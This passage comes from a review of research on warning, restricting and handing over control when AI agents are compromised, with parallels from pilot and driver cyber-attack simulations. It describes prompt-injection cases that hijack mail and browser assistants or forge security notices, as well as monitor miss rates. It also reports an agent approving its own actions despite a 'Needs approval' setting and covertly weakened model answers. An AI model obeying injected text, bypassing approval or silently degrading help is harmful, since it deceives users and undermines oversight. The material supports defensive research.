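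Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a statement was from 0 to 100. Those with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot promoted, while those with DISARM moved 3.3 points. DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and thought its advice was more biased.

The results probably differ from HAT-Lab's because the warnings gave people different information. People who see the flattering phrase highlighted, with a reason for it, are unlikely to take the label as a guarantee of safety. An icon that only recommends caution leaves them to find the problem themselves, and they may trust the system more if they find nothing. This remains a hypothesis because no experiment has compared a general and a specific warning on the same hijacked agent.

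DISARM may also have made people suspicious in general. Like HAT-Lab, the experiment had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have resisted good advice just as strongly if someone had labelled it manipulative.

### Changing minds more than behaviour

DISARM lowered people's opinion of the chatbot more than their intention to act on its advice. Ratings of its ethics fell by 0.85 standard deviations and ratings of its reliability by 0.78, while intention to act fell by 0.52. People only stated this intention, and nobody had to spend money or follow the advice.

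The conversations show a similar gap. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. In 40.5%, the user carried on without resisting. Users argued with the content of the advice in 28.4% and challenged the chatbot's motives in 4.6%. The less often users resisted, the further they tended to move towards the promoted belief, but people who were easier to persuade may also have been less inclined to argue, so this does not show that arguing protected anyone.

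Research on ordinary AI mistakes has also found only a weak link between doubt and action. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with plausible but false answers. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can be sceptical without checking, or check without finding the error. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so they can't show at which stage a warning failed.

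General warnings were the least effective in this review. In one randomised trial, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, teaching people to doubt AI as a source made them more sceptical of it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

A third experiment, by Bo and colleagues, gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems. It tested a standing disclaimer, highlights on words the model was unsure of, and advice that left the final answer for the reader to work out. Blanchard and colleagues report that each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but generally did not help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI badly. None of these studies involved an attacker,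 who could choose errors that are especially hard to spot.

Experiencing an attack might make people more careful than a disclaimer does. In HAT-Lab, over 90% of the people who noticed an attack under the reminder or the alert said they would be more careful in future. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training people with simulated attacks. They did not follow participants over time, so it is unknown whether this caution lasted or changed what people did.

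People can also respond to a warning by continuing to use the compromised system, but more carefully. Participants in the DISARM experiment had no choice, because each had to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues warn that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which alerts people to manipulation but also implies that it is safe to continue. They suggest offering clear ways out, such as a new conversation, a different agent or a non-AI source. A label beside a suspicious summary could falsely reassure the employee in the same way if the assistant keeps working.

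### Where a warning gets its facts

Across these experiments, warnings helped most when they concerned a particular output and gave people something they could easily check. HAT-Lab's alert worked best when the evidence was visible on the screen, and most of the improvement in the approval study came from giving people the relevant facts. Blanchard and colleagues report a similar result for AI mistakes. Citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail also helped people find its errors.

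Prior knowledge can also help people reject bad advice. In the study by Lit and colleagues, people tended to reject bad advice when it contradicted something they already knew, such as that a computer should run only one antivirus program. They were easier to mislead about firewalls, which few of them understood. Lit and colleagues propose two measures that they did not test. A company's chatbot would display its advice separately from its step-by-step directions, and it would link the advice to policy documents on a trusted server.

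Specific warnings need accurate information about the attack, which was unusually easy to get in these experiments. DISARM's labels came from the manipulative chatbot itself, which the researchers had instructed to choose a tactic before writing each reply. A real attacker would not reveal its tactics. When Smith and colleagues tried to label replies from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately. A language model used as a classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance, with kappa scores of 0.010 to 0.106 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. HAT-Lab's alert was also tested under easy conditions, because it never interrupted anyone who was working with an uncompromised agent.

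The volunteers who used the consequence screen also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the monitor that would have to produce those statements caught 107 of 120 scripted violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. It did worse when part of the record was missing, catching 51 of 80 violations that could be recognised only by connecting several steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete.

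If the monitor misses a violation, it never appears on the screen, and its absence may reassure the person approving the action. Hossain and colleagues say that people now have to trust the summary too, and that a confident but wrong one could cause the overreliance it is supposed to prevent. They recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries. Until someone runs that test, the approval study shows only how people use good summaries.

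The researchers also let the monitor block suspicious actions without asking anyone. Two small open models working on attacked tasks carried out unauthorised actions in 13 of 240 runs, compared with 110 without blocking. They completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks, down from 214. The volunteers judged different test cases, so the results aren't directly comparable. But people with the best screen still approved almost a quarter of malicious requests, which is a good reason not to leave users a decision that a monitor can make reliably.

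## Stopping, restricting and handing over control

People judge a threat by a system's actions as well as its messages. If the mail assistant stops halfway through the inbox, the employee will probably take the threat more seriously than if it finishes and adds a note about a strange invoice. An operator can choose among six responses to a suspected compromise, listed here from mildest to most severe.

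| Response | What the employee sees | What it suggests | Cost of a false alarm | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the instruction and report it | A finished summary with a note about the invoice | Someone tried an attack, and it probably failed | A few seconds of reading | Forge the note and add a link to a fake login page |
| Ask for approval | A question before a file goes out | The action is risky, with or without an attack | An interruption | Make a harmful action look routine |
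| Continue with fewer permissions | Summaries as usual, but no outgoing mail | An attack might succeed, but the work is still worth doing | Lost features | Distort the summary, which needs no permission |
| Pause | Work stops and the platform saves its state | Something may already have gone wrong | A delay until someone looks | Set off pauses to hold up the company's work |
| Hand over to a person | A list of unfinished tasks to do herself | The assistant's judgement is no longer good enough | Her time | Give her false notes, or attack when nobody is available |
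| Shut down | No assistant at all | The system itself is in doubt | All of its work, and perhaps some evidence | Plant text that disables every assistant in the company |

A severe response doesn't always mean that an attack is likely, because the stopping rule also depends on the stakes. Approval requests are especially hard to interpret. If the assistant always asks before sending a file, the request is no evidence of an attack. When a detector triggers a request, the assistant should make it look different from a routine one and give the reason.

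### Ignoring an instruction and reporting it

Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude in Chrome, scans web pages and emails with detectors called probes. When a probe flags a possible injection, the software warns the model to treat the content with suspicion and "if needed" to check with the user, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The warning therefore goes first to the model under attack, and the user learns of it only if the model passes it on. If an injection comes from a supplier's hijacked email account, for example, and the model resists it without telling the user, the user can't alert the supplier. If the injection succeeds, the model may not pass the warning on.

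A second safeguard, which depends less on the model's cooperation, is a classifier that compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that do not match. Anthropic tested both safeguards with attacks from professional testers. With both in place, the success rate of attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 fell from 3.8% to zero. Against Claude Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks succeeded with the safeguards on, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions.

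Microsoft's email filter acts before the assistant reads anything. Microsoft's *Prompt injection protection for email* (2026) announces the filter, which quarantines messages containing instructions aimed at AI assistants. O365Reports, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, explains that the filter labels such a message as phishing, adds a tag for administrators and by default deletes it after 15 days. If the filter quarantines a genuine invoice by mistake, the employee may never know it arrived.

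Administrators also get information that ordinary users may not see. The audit log for Microsoft's Copilot assistant records whether Microsoft detected an injection in a document Copilot opened. Microsoft's guide for investigators describes a similar flag for jailbreaks, according to TechInformed. The log leaves out the full text of prompts and replies, which investigators must retrieve with another tool. Freelancers who work alone have no administrator to read such a log.

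In June 2025, Google said that users see a security notice with a "Learn more" link when a filter stops malicious instructions in a file Gemini is summarising. Users may rarely follow the link, since browser users seldom open such explanations.

Attackers can imitate these notices. The security company Permiso showed that text hidden in an email could make Copilot end its summary with an alert about a sign-in from an unrecognised device, with a button to "secure" the account. Another firm, 0DIN, did something similar with Gemini. Genuine notices should therefore appear in the platform's strip outside the conversation.

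### Asking for approval

Attacks that look like ordinary business are hard for filters to catch. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and told the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in a test. To stop such an attack, a filter would have to recognise that the email is deceptive, often without the context to do so. OpenAI therefore also tries to limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds in deceiving it.

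One safeguard limits which web addresses an agent opens automatically, because an attacker can get the agent to leak private data by opening an address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an index of public addresses, kept by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If the exact address is already in the index, it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and the agent opens it automatically. Otherwise, the agent may have to try another site, or the user sees a dialog headed "Check this link is safe", which displays the address and says that it may share data from the conversation.

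OpenAI decided against a simple list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one. Strict lists would also produce many false alarms and teach people to click through warnings. OpenAI's check covers only data in the web address, so a page that passes can still contain a prompt injection.

An approval request helps only if the user can see what is wrong with the action. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox made the agent send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. A user who saw that letter before it went out would have refused to approve it, but could more easily miss contracts attached to a normal-looking message.

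Two surveys from 2026 describe the choices in approval design. For the first, Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and sorted their controls by how much they demand of the user and how much security they provide:

- Sixteen products let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open. This takes moderate effort and gives moderate protection, but the boundaries tend to widen with each click on "always allow". Only two products offered a way to narrow them.
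- Fifteen ask for approval as the agent works. This can stop any single action, but one programming task can produce dozens of requests, and people tire of reading them.
- Fourteen let users write rules. Most people can write a rule in plain language, but the agent's own model then has to interpret and obey it, and an injection may have hijacked that model. Software can enforce formal rules reliably, but few people can write them. An automatic rule writer missed nearly 30% of the rules it should have produced.

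The survey found no product that checked each action against the user's original request. Claude in Chrome's classifier now does something very close to this, so the finding is out of date.

Wang, Li and Tian argue that people must stay involved because only they know what they want. An employee who asks an agent to "deal with my mail" hasn't specified which addresses she trusts, and a better model can't supply that information. When she has to approve an attachment, however, she knows what she wants but can't easily tell what the agent has put in the file. Even the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did not fully solve this problem. It seems better to ask her before the work starts which information may leave the company, then have software enforce her answer. Wang, Li and Tian also suggest settling ambiguities before a task begins and having a model draft rules for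 the user to edit.

The second survey, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), reviewed 21 permission systems, nearly all from research papers. None combined low effort for the user, formally precise rules and enforcement that does not depend on an AI's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which a user who discovers a compromise would need to do.

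The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most either asked for approval often or left the decision to an AI reviewer over which the user had little control. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did have a visible switch for its reviewer, which was off by default. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft without asking while that setting was on. The browser's technical log showed that Claude had marked the action as not requiring approval. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI states that the agent asks before sensitive steps such as purchases, but the product determines which steps count as sensitive.

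Someone who has chosen "Needs approval" will reasonably assume that if the agent has not asked her anything, it has done nothing that requires permission. If the agent sometimes approves its own actions, that assumption is wrong, and she may miss the first sign of an attack.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the three modes the product now offers. In manual mode, the user approves each action. In automatic mode, a classifier blocks unsafe actions, and Claude then looks for a safer way to finish or pauses to ask the user. If the blocks continue, Claude starts asking about every step. In the third mode, nothing checks Claude's actions. Constantin reports that the forged-click attack on this product became critical in the mode without approvals, because the assistant then read the user's data silently.

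The switch from automatic approval to constant questions is useful because it suggests that something keeps steering the agent off course. An attacker could also trigger the switch, hoping that the user tires of the questions and approves a harmful action. In December 2025, Google described a similar design for Gemini in Chrome. A second model, which never sees the raw web page, vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal, and the agent can return control to the user after repeated vetoes.

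### Working with fewer permissions

Restricting an assistant's permissions limits the damage even if the attack goes undetected. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company caps the refunds.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode works this way. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The mode restricts browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker, and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. Injections can still reach the model, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* explains that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. Codex keeps its network access, and in managed workspaces administrators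 must decide separately which connected apps to allow.

A user or administrator turns on Lockdown Mode in advance, not in response to a detected attack. The "LOCKDOWN MODE" label in the message box therefore shows that the restrictions apply, not whether anyone has attacked. On the web, a user can click the label to lift the restrictions for one chat. Hidden text could make ChatGPT tell her that it can't finish its task until she does.

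OpenAI's Elevated Risk label, an orange shield on features such as network access for Codex, is also a standing notice. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says the label marks risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. It may help someone decide whether to turn a feature on, but it does not change if the system is hijacked.

An operator could apply similar restrictions automatically when a detector raises an alarm. The mail assistant would lose its right to send messages outside the company but could go on sorting newsletters. A false alarm would then disrupt less work than if the assistant stopped completely. The employee would need to know about the restriction so that she doesn't assume her replies have gone out. She would also need to know that the summaries may still be wrong, because hidden text can make the assistant change a bank account number in a summary without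 sending any messages.

### What to tell a suspected jailbreaker

In a suspected jailbreak, the user may be the attacker. Explaining a block in detail would show an attacker what to change, but blocking silently would leave an innocent user wondering what went wrong. Anthropic tried both silent and visible responses to suspected misuse in 2026.

Claude Fable 5 came out in June with visible restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Another restriction weakened its answers to requests for help building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers found the policy in the model's 319-page safety document and accused the company of secret sabotage. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, as reported by Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability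 limits on Claude Fable 5*.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement giving the company's reason for the secrecy. According to the statement, visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they must be robust. Hidden ones can be narrower and catch fewer innocent users. But an innocent user who is caught can't know it or appeal. She might blame the weak answer on the model's ability when the system is working against her request. To her, this would look much like a compromise, and people who know that a company does this have less reason to trust any disappointing answer.

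Anthropic now switches flagged requests to a less capable model, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes how this works for Fable 5 and 5.1. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to another model. The Context (2026) quotes a notice that the safety measures "flagged this message for cybersecurity or biology topics". This names the subject without revealing which words set off the classifier.

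A visible restriction still annoys people if it is too broad. The Context quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post loosely related to cybersecurity. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. An older Anthropic help page suggests that users rephrase a question if the filter wrongly flags it, but someone searching for a jailbreak would also do this.

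The classifiers also check files, search results and memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. An attacker could put a paragraph about malware in an invoice and force an employee's assistant onto a weaker model. A notice that "this message" was flagged would then wrongly identify the user's message as the source. Saying that "something in this conversation or its files" was flagged would be more accurate and less accusatory.

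Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops, to make organised probing more expensive. Users whose harmless requests are wrongly blocked can pay too, although the company says its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges.

Removing the answer can be confusing too. In a forum post titled *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a user of Google's developer tool complained that it had begun erasing whole responses instead of stopping at the violation and leaving the earlier text on the screen. The old behaviour helped this user fix a story, but it would also have shown an attacker where the filter reacted. One complaint doesn't show how many people the change affected.

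A reasonable middle ground is to tell the user that the system has blocked the request, name the broad subject and offer a way to appeal. The operator's log can keep the detector's score and the text that triggered it.

### Stopping in a safe state

Pausing in response to serious evidence of a compromise can leave a system in a dangerous state. In automated driving, engineers aim for a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016, the field's standard vocabulary, defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has failed, the vehicle might stop in its lane, pull out of traffic or return to its depot. A level 3 car, which drives itself but needs a person on standby, prompts that person to take over. A level 4 vehicle has to reach the minimal risk condition without human help.

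A system must assess its situation correctly to choose a suitable fallback. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the vehicle pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. No attacker was involved, but someone who can falsify a system's inputs could deliberately cause the same kind of error.

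For the mail assistant, a safe state means that the server holds outgoing messages, the assistant can't change any settings, its scheduled tasks stop and its log stays intact. A stop button in the chat window may not achieve this. If the hijacked assistant has already created a rule that forwards new mail to the attacker, the server will keep applying it. Other agents need a different fallback. For example, an agent halfway through paying salaries should finish the current payment and record who has received money, because an abrupt halt could lead someone to pay the same people twice.

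A car's fallback usually relies on software that still works as its makers intended. But a compromised agent may ignore an instruction to stop or only appear to obey it, so the platform has to cut off its access from outside.

Shutting down goes further than pausing. The operator revokes the assistant's passwords and stops every copy running on the same weights. This makes sense if someone has altered the weights, because even restricted work would then be unreliable. Staff should first save the logs and the assistant's memory, since a shutdown could erase evidence. A suspicious email is rarely enough reason to shut everything down. If it were, an attacker could disable all the company's assistants by sending each of them one message.

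### Handing over to a person

A useful handover requires enough time, the right information and a person who can do the task. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over after a request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop. A severe failure can trigger the stop immediately.

The mail assistant can give the employee much more time to take over, because the server can usually hold messages for an hour with little harm. It should therefore pause before handing over control, so that files don't keep leaving the company while the employee works out what happened.

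She then needs to know what the assistant has done, what it left unfinished and what it could access. She should get this information from the mail server, not from the assistant. ChatGPT's agent already hands control back to the user when it needs a password, according to a guide from Magic Mirror Security. This handover is easy if the login page is genuine, since the user knows what to type. But an injection could lead the agent to a fake page, and the handover would then help the attacker steal the password.

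Some products rely on the user to notice the problem. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises people to stop the task if Claude suddenly changes the subject, opens unexpected sites or asks for sensitive information. This works only if they are watching. OpenAI's agent has a "Watch Mode" that requires the user to keep the browser tab active on sensitive sites, though a user can keep a tab active without looking at it.

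The person who takes over also needs the skill and authority to do the work. The employee can answer her own mail and knows whether Hartwell Supplies has recently changed banks, but she may not be able to remove a forwarding rule from the server or revoke the assistant's passwords. The IT security desk can do both but knows nothing about the supplier. The employee and the desk may therefore have to take over different parts of the job. If the alarm sounds at two in the morning, the server should hold the messages until both are at work.

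## How pilots and drivers respond to attacked systems

A handover works only if the person taking over believes that something is wrong and responds sensibly. Most experiments on this have put pilots and drivers in simulators, where researchers can give a warning with or without staging an attack, so they can compare true warnings with false ones, which HAT-Lab and DISARM could not do. The attacked systems are needles, alarms and dashboards, so participants did not have to judge fluent text from a hijacked model. But pilots and drivers face some of the same choices as the employee with the mail assistant, such as which information to stop believing and whether to carry on.

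### True and false warnings in a cockpit

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, asked 22 pilots to fly an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator, telling them the study was about cockpit design. A needle in the cockpit pointed towards a radio beacon, and the pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching it. For half the pilots, the researchers simulated an attack on the beacon. Eight miles out, the needle swung round 180 degrees, as it normally does when an aircraft passes over a beacon. A pilot who believed the needle would think he had overshot and turn too early. For the other half, the needle worked properly.

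Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. An air traffic controller gave the warning by radio, saying that the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack", and then barred further radio contact for security reasons, so the pilots couldn't ask which systems to distrust. For pilots whose beacon was working, the warning was a false alarm.

| | Workload, as pilots rated it (0 to 100) | Correct turns |
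|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 24.1 | 11 of 11 |
| No attack, false warning | 37.0 | 8 of 11 |
| Attack, no warning | 48.9 | 4 of 10 |
| Attack, true warning | 41.7 | 7 of 10 |

A true warning lowered pilots' workload, probably because it explained the needle's strange behavior, while a false one raised it by sending them to look for a problem that did not exist. The evidence for the increase is much stronger than for the decrease, which is barely statistically significant even in a test that looks only for a change in the expected direction.

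After each flight, the pilots rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. When they received no warning, their average rating was 3.95 after flights with an attack and 5.49 after flights without one. Some loss of trust was warranted, because the needle had misled them. But the simulated attack was on a beacon on the ground, and nothing was wrong with the aircraft. A well-calibrated pilot would have distrusted that beacon but kept trusting the other instruments. A single score for the whole system can't show whether the pilots did this.

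The pilots in the attack group were also more experienced, with an average of 6,063 flight hours compared with 951 in the other group, and about ten years older. These differences may explain part of the gap in trust. The comparison between warned and unwarned flights doesn't have this weakness, because the same pilots flew both. In that comparison, the warning made no significant difference to trust. That seems reasonable for the false alarm, since the pilots gave their ratings after a flight in which the instruments had behaved normally.

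Warnings also had no significant effect on decisions. Fifteen of 21 pilots turned correctly with a warning, and 15 of 21 without. The totals were equal because, with a warning, three more pilots under attack got the turn right and three more of those not under attack got it wrong. Both changes could be due to chance. If they were real, a true warning would raise the share of correct turns by 30 percentage points and a false one would lower it by 27, so this kind of warning would do more good than harm only if at least about half the warnings were true. If only 8.3% were true, as in the earlier mail detector example, 1,000 warnings would prevent about 25 wrong turns and cause about 250.

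A more informative warning might work better. When the researchers asked what the controller should have told them, the pilots said they wanted to know which components the attack affected and what the consequences might be.

Suspicion also took attention away from flying. Gontar and colleagues tracked the pilots' eyes for 25 seconds from the moment the attack began, or would have begun. Pilots who faced neither an attack nor a warning spent 60% of their looking time on the basic flying instruments, such as speed and altitude. A false warning cut this to 39%, and an attack without a warning cut it to 35%.

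### Blaming a broken instrument

According to Gontar and colleagues, the pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when they tried to work out what was wrong. Student pilots made the same mistake in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Such attacks on real aircraft have increased sharply. Thirty students flew a simulated light aircraft three times while the researchers falsified its data, and no alarm sounded on any flight. The false data led towards the wrong airport on one flight and towards the wrong one of two parallel runways, in bad weather, on another. On the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

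At first, all the students appeared to assume that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. They took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, ranging from 52 seconds for beginners to 42 for the most qualified. The more experienced students handled the flights better and were more likely to radio for help when they were unsure, but they knew no more about spoofing.

A wrong diagnosis can do harm even if the pilot ignores the false reading, because the diagnosis also determines what else the pilot distrusts. On the flights with false speeds, the researchers counted students as misled if they decided that the airspeed indicator had failed, began the wrong procedure and ignored other instruments that were still correct. They classed a flight as dangerous if, for example, the student dived steeply to regain speed that the aircraft had never lost.

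Durieux and colleagues measured confidence in GPS only before the flights, when it averaged 4.78 out of 6, so they can't tell how much the attacks reduced trust. The students spent 71% of their looking time on the group of readings that included the false ones, which gives some idea of how much they relied on that group. On the flight to the wrong airport, a map on a second screen still showed the aircraft's true path, because the simulator could not falsify it. Anyone who compared the two screens could have seen the aircraft leaving its route.

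The researchers watched eye movements and timed them with a stopwatch, so the percentages are approximate. They also left out air traffic control, which might have noticed the deviation on a real flight.

### Switching off safety systems

Attackers can also make a safety system so disruptive that the crew turn it off. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) simulated radio attacks on three systems, one per flight, with 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320.

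| System | Attack | Response of the 30 pilots | Felt less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | A false "Pull up" alarm at about 500 feet, during a normal approach | 20 abandoned the first landing; 12 eventually switched the system off | 14 |
| Collision avoidance | Up to ten alerts about aircraft that did not exist | 26 reduced the alerts, including 11 who switched the system off | 28 |
| Instrument landing | False guidance to a point 2 km too far along the runway | 26 abandoned the first landing; most then used other guidance | 19 |

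The attack on the collision-avoidance system was the most disruptive. The system normally announces nearby traffic and, if an aircraft comes too close, orders the pilot to climb or descend within seconds. Some pilots said they receive at most one such order a year. In the simulator, all but one pilot obeyed every order for as long as they left the system fully on, so they repeatedly climbed and descended steeply when there was nothing to avoid. On average, they obeyed more than four before turning the orders off.

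By then, the pilots had good reason to distrust the orders. They were frequent, the invented aircraft moved oddly, and air traffic control could not see those aircraft. Obeying another order could also have brought the pilots close to a real aircraft. Turning the system off is harder to justify, because the 11 pilots who did so would also have received no alerts about real aircraft. Fifteen others ended the flight on a middle setting, which announces traffic but gives no orders. This seems to fit the evidence better, because they could still check each announcement with the controller. Three pilots suspected that the alerts were false but left the system fully on because they thought a lower setting was too risky.

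The right response to the terrain alarm depended on what other evidence the pilot had. Ten pilots landed on the first approach despite the alarm, and seven of them had recognised it as false. Most of those who later switched the system off said they were sure where they were relative to the ground. The land was fairly flat and some of them knew the airport, so they had good evidence against the alarm. A pilot with the same suspicion in cloud over mountains would have much less to check it against, and switching the system off could be fatal.

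In the landing attack, some pilots distrusted only the part of the system that was false. An instrument landing system gives vertical guidance down to the runway and separate horizontal guidance along its centre line. The attack falsified only the vertical guidance. Of the 26 pilots who abandoned their first approach, eight kept using the horizontal guidance. The other 18 switched to satellite navigation, radar directions, a radio beacon or their own view of the runway. They gave up horizontal guidance that still worked, but avoiding both kinds is sensible when a pilot can't tell which is false and has a good alternative. On average, the pilots abandoned the first approach at 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown, so they had little time to work out what was wrong.

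Many of these pilots may have been quicker to suspect an attack than they would be at work, because they knew the study was about cyber-attacks on aircraft, though not which attacks to expect. Each flew without a co-pilot, using gaming computers and generic controls. For each attack, at least 27 of the 30 said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft, but they were answering the experimenter face to face.

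The collision system's middle setting is worth copying in AI products. If an attacker floods a mail assistant's detector with false alarms, the employee could use such a setting to have the detector hold suspicious messages without interrupting her, instead of switching it off.

### Open and silent attacks on cars

Ransomware attackers reveal the attack because they want payment, while other attacks and faults give the person no indication. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared open ransomware with a silent failure in a driving simulator. The 37 people who completed the study did a word search on paper while the car steered, controlled its speed and overtook on a motorway. On one ride, the turn signals failed as the car overtook, and nothing alerted the driver. On another, a message appeared on the touchscreen at the same point, with the driver's name and a demand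 for £200 in Bitcoin. A third ride went normally. The car drove properly throughout and never prompted anyone to take over.

Nobody took over driving on the normal ride, while six people did after the silent failure and nine after the ransomware. The difference between six and nine could be chance. The difference was clearer for the word search, which 32 people returned to after the silent failure and 24 after the ransomware. Payre and colleagues treat returning to it as a measure of trust, since someone who does so is leaving the driving to the car.

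The trust people reported is less consistent. In *Under pressure*, average trust scores did not differ significantly between the three rides, although people who took over reported less trust than those who did not. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (2022), reports that trust fell after both failures, especially after the ransomware. The ransomware therefore seems to have reduced trust more than the silent failure did, but not on every measure. The silent failure may have had less effect because people missed it. Of the six who took over after it, only one mentioned the turn signals.

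The 73% who let the car drive on after the ransomware turned out to be right, because its driving was unaffected, but they could not have known that. Drivers also used the hacked touchscreen to switch automated driving on and off, so an intruder who could write on it might have been able to do more. According to the 2022 paper, participants seemed to separate the risks of a connected car from the risks of an automated one. Separating them is reasonable when the screen has an ordinary fault, but not when someone has hacked it.

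But taking over was risky too. One driver who saw the ransomware took over and crashed about four seconds after it appeared. People who took over also steered less steadily than the car did. The safest course was probably to put the puzzle down, watch the road and take control when the traffic allowed. Payre and colleagues' measure would record this as a loss of trust, and that loss would have been warranted.

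Robotaxi passengers can't take the wheel. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) put 50 people in the passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi for three rides. One ride was normal. On another, the car changed its route without notice. On the third, the tablet they used to manage the trip froze and displayed a demand for payment to resume the trip. The passengers rated each ride on scales from 1 to 5.

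| | Normal ride | Silent route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Feeling of safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Confidence that personal data was protected | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks reduced trust, with no significant difference between them. The ransomware did significantly more damage on the other three measures. Alam and colleagues suggest that once something has violated people's trust, a more severe attack does not reduce that trust much further in the short term.

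Passengers were clearly right to lose trust after the route change, because somebody else was deciding where the car went. The attack was silent in that the car didn't announce it, but passengers could notice the wrong streets, unlike the drivers in Payre and colleagues' study, who were looking at a puzzle. A frozen tablet is weaker evidence that an intruder controls the car, so it might be expected to reduce trust less than the route change did. But passengers also lost the tablet's SOS function, which was a good reason to feel less safe. The larger fall in confidence about personal data was reasonable too, since an intruder had visibly got into a device that held their details.

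These findings come from questionnaires, and the study did not test whether anyone would have got out of the car. Most participants were young, and 80% had a master's degree or doctorate.

### Noticing without acting

People can notice an attack and still carry on. Aliebrahimi (2022), in *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, tested 20 drivers in a simulated car that steered and maintained its speed but needed their supervision. Aliebrahimi told them to take over if necessary and did not mention cybersecurity. Each driver experienced four attacks in random order.

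| Attack | Drivers who noticed | Noticed and stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A flashing light that blinded the driver and the car's sensors | 19 | 12 |
| Stickers that kept the car from recognising a stop sign | 15 | 7 |
| An instrument panel that went off and on | 19 | 0 |
| Traffic lights that changed every two seconds | 19 | 13 |

After 72 of the 80 drives, drivers picked the unusual event from a list of answers, which counted as noticing it. In 40 of those 72 drives, they did not stop. The list may have reminded them of the event or let them guess, and a correct answer doesn't show that they suspected an attack.

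Aliebrahimi counted a complete stop as the safest response to every attack. That is hard to dispute for the flashing light, because the car was heading for a pedestrian whom the driver could not see. The seven people who noticed the light and relied on the car anyway trusted it too much. The instrument panel is harder to judge, because a driver who suspects a loose wire might reasonably continue to the next exit, while one who suspects an intruder in the car's electronics should stop as soon as it is safe. The panel looked the same either way, and its flickering did not suggest any particular harm. Aliebrahimi concludes that people are more likely to take over when they already know what harm could follow, such as a car running a red light.

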